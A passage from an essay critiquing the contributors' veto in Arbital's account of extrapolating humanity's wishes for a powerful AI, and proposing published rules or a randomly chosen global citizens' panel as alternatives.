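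The contributors' veto does more than prevent things. In Arbital's example, rejecting the first result removes the selfish part of what 90% of people want, and the extrapolation then starts again without it. If those people had nothing else to contribute, only the wishes of the other 10% would count. Defenders can compare the veto to a court striking down a law without writing a new one, but the public can amend the constitution that gives a court its power, and the court publishes its reasons.

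The argument for the veto appeals to equal consideration, because the veto protects beings who would otherwise count for nothing. That can justify having a veto, but it doesn't justify giving it to the contributors. Paying for a machine doesn't make someone a better judge of cruelty, and the contributors might be the selfish ones. Arbital's scenario assumes they aren't, but if they were, they could use the same procedure to block a decent majority. The veto would also be another prediction that nobody could verify, since the contributors' extrapolated selves would cast it, not the contributors.

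A rule against creating people in order to hurt them would protect the victims more directly, and everyone could read it in advance. Yudkowsky resisted writing such rules because he expected to get some of them wrong. If the builders also want a human check, they could give it to a randomly chosen panel like South Korea's, but drawn from the whole world. Its members could hear from experts who disagree about the predicted future, discuss it for as long as they needed, and then vote yes or no. The result would be harder to keep secret than with a single judge, because more people would see it, and the panel would still judge it by today's values, as the Greeks would have done. But the farmer would have the same chance of a seat as the investor.
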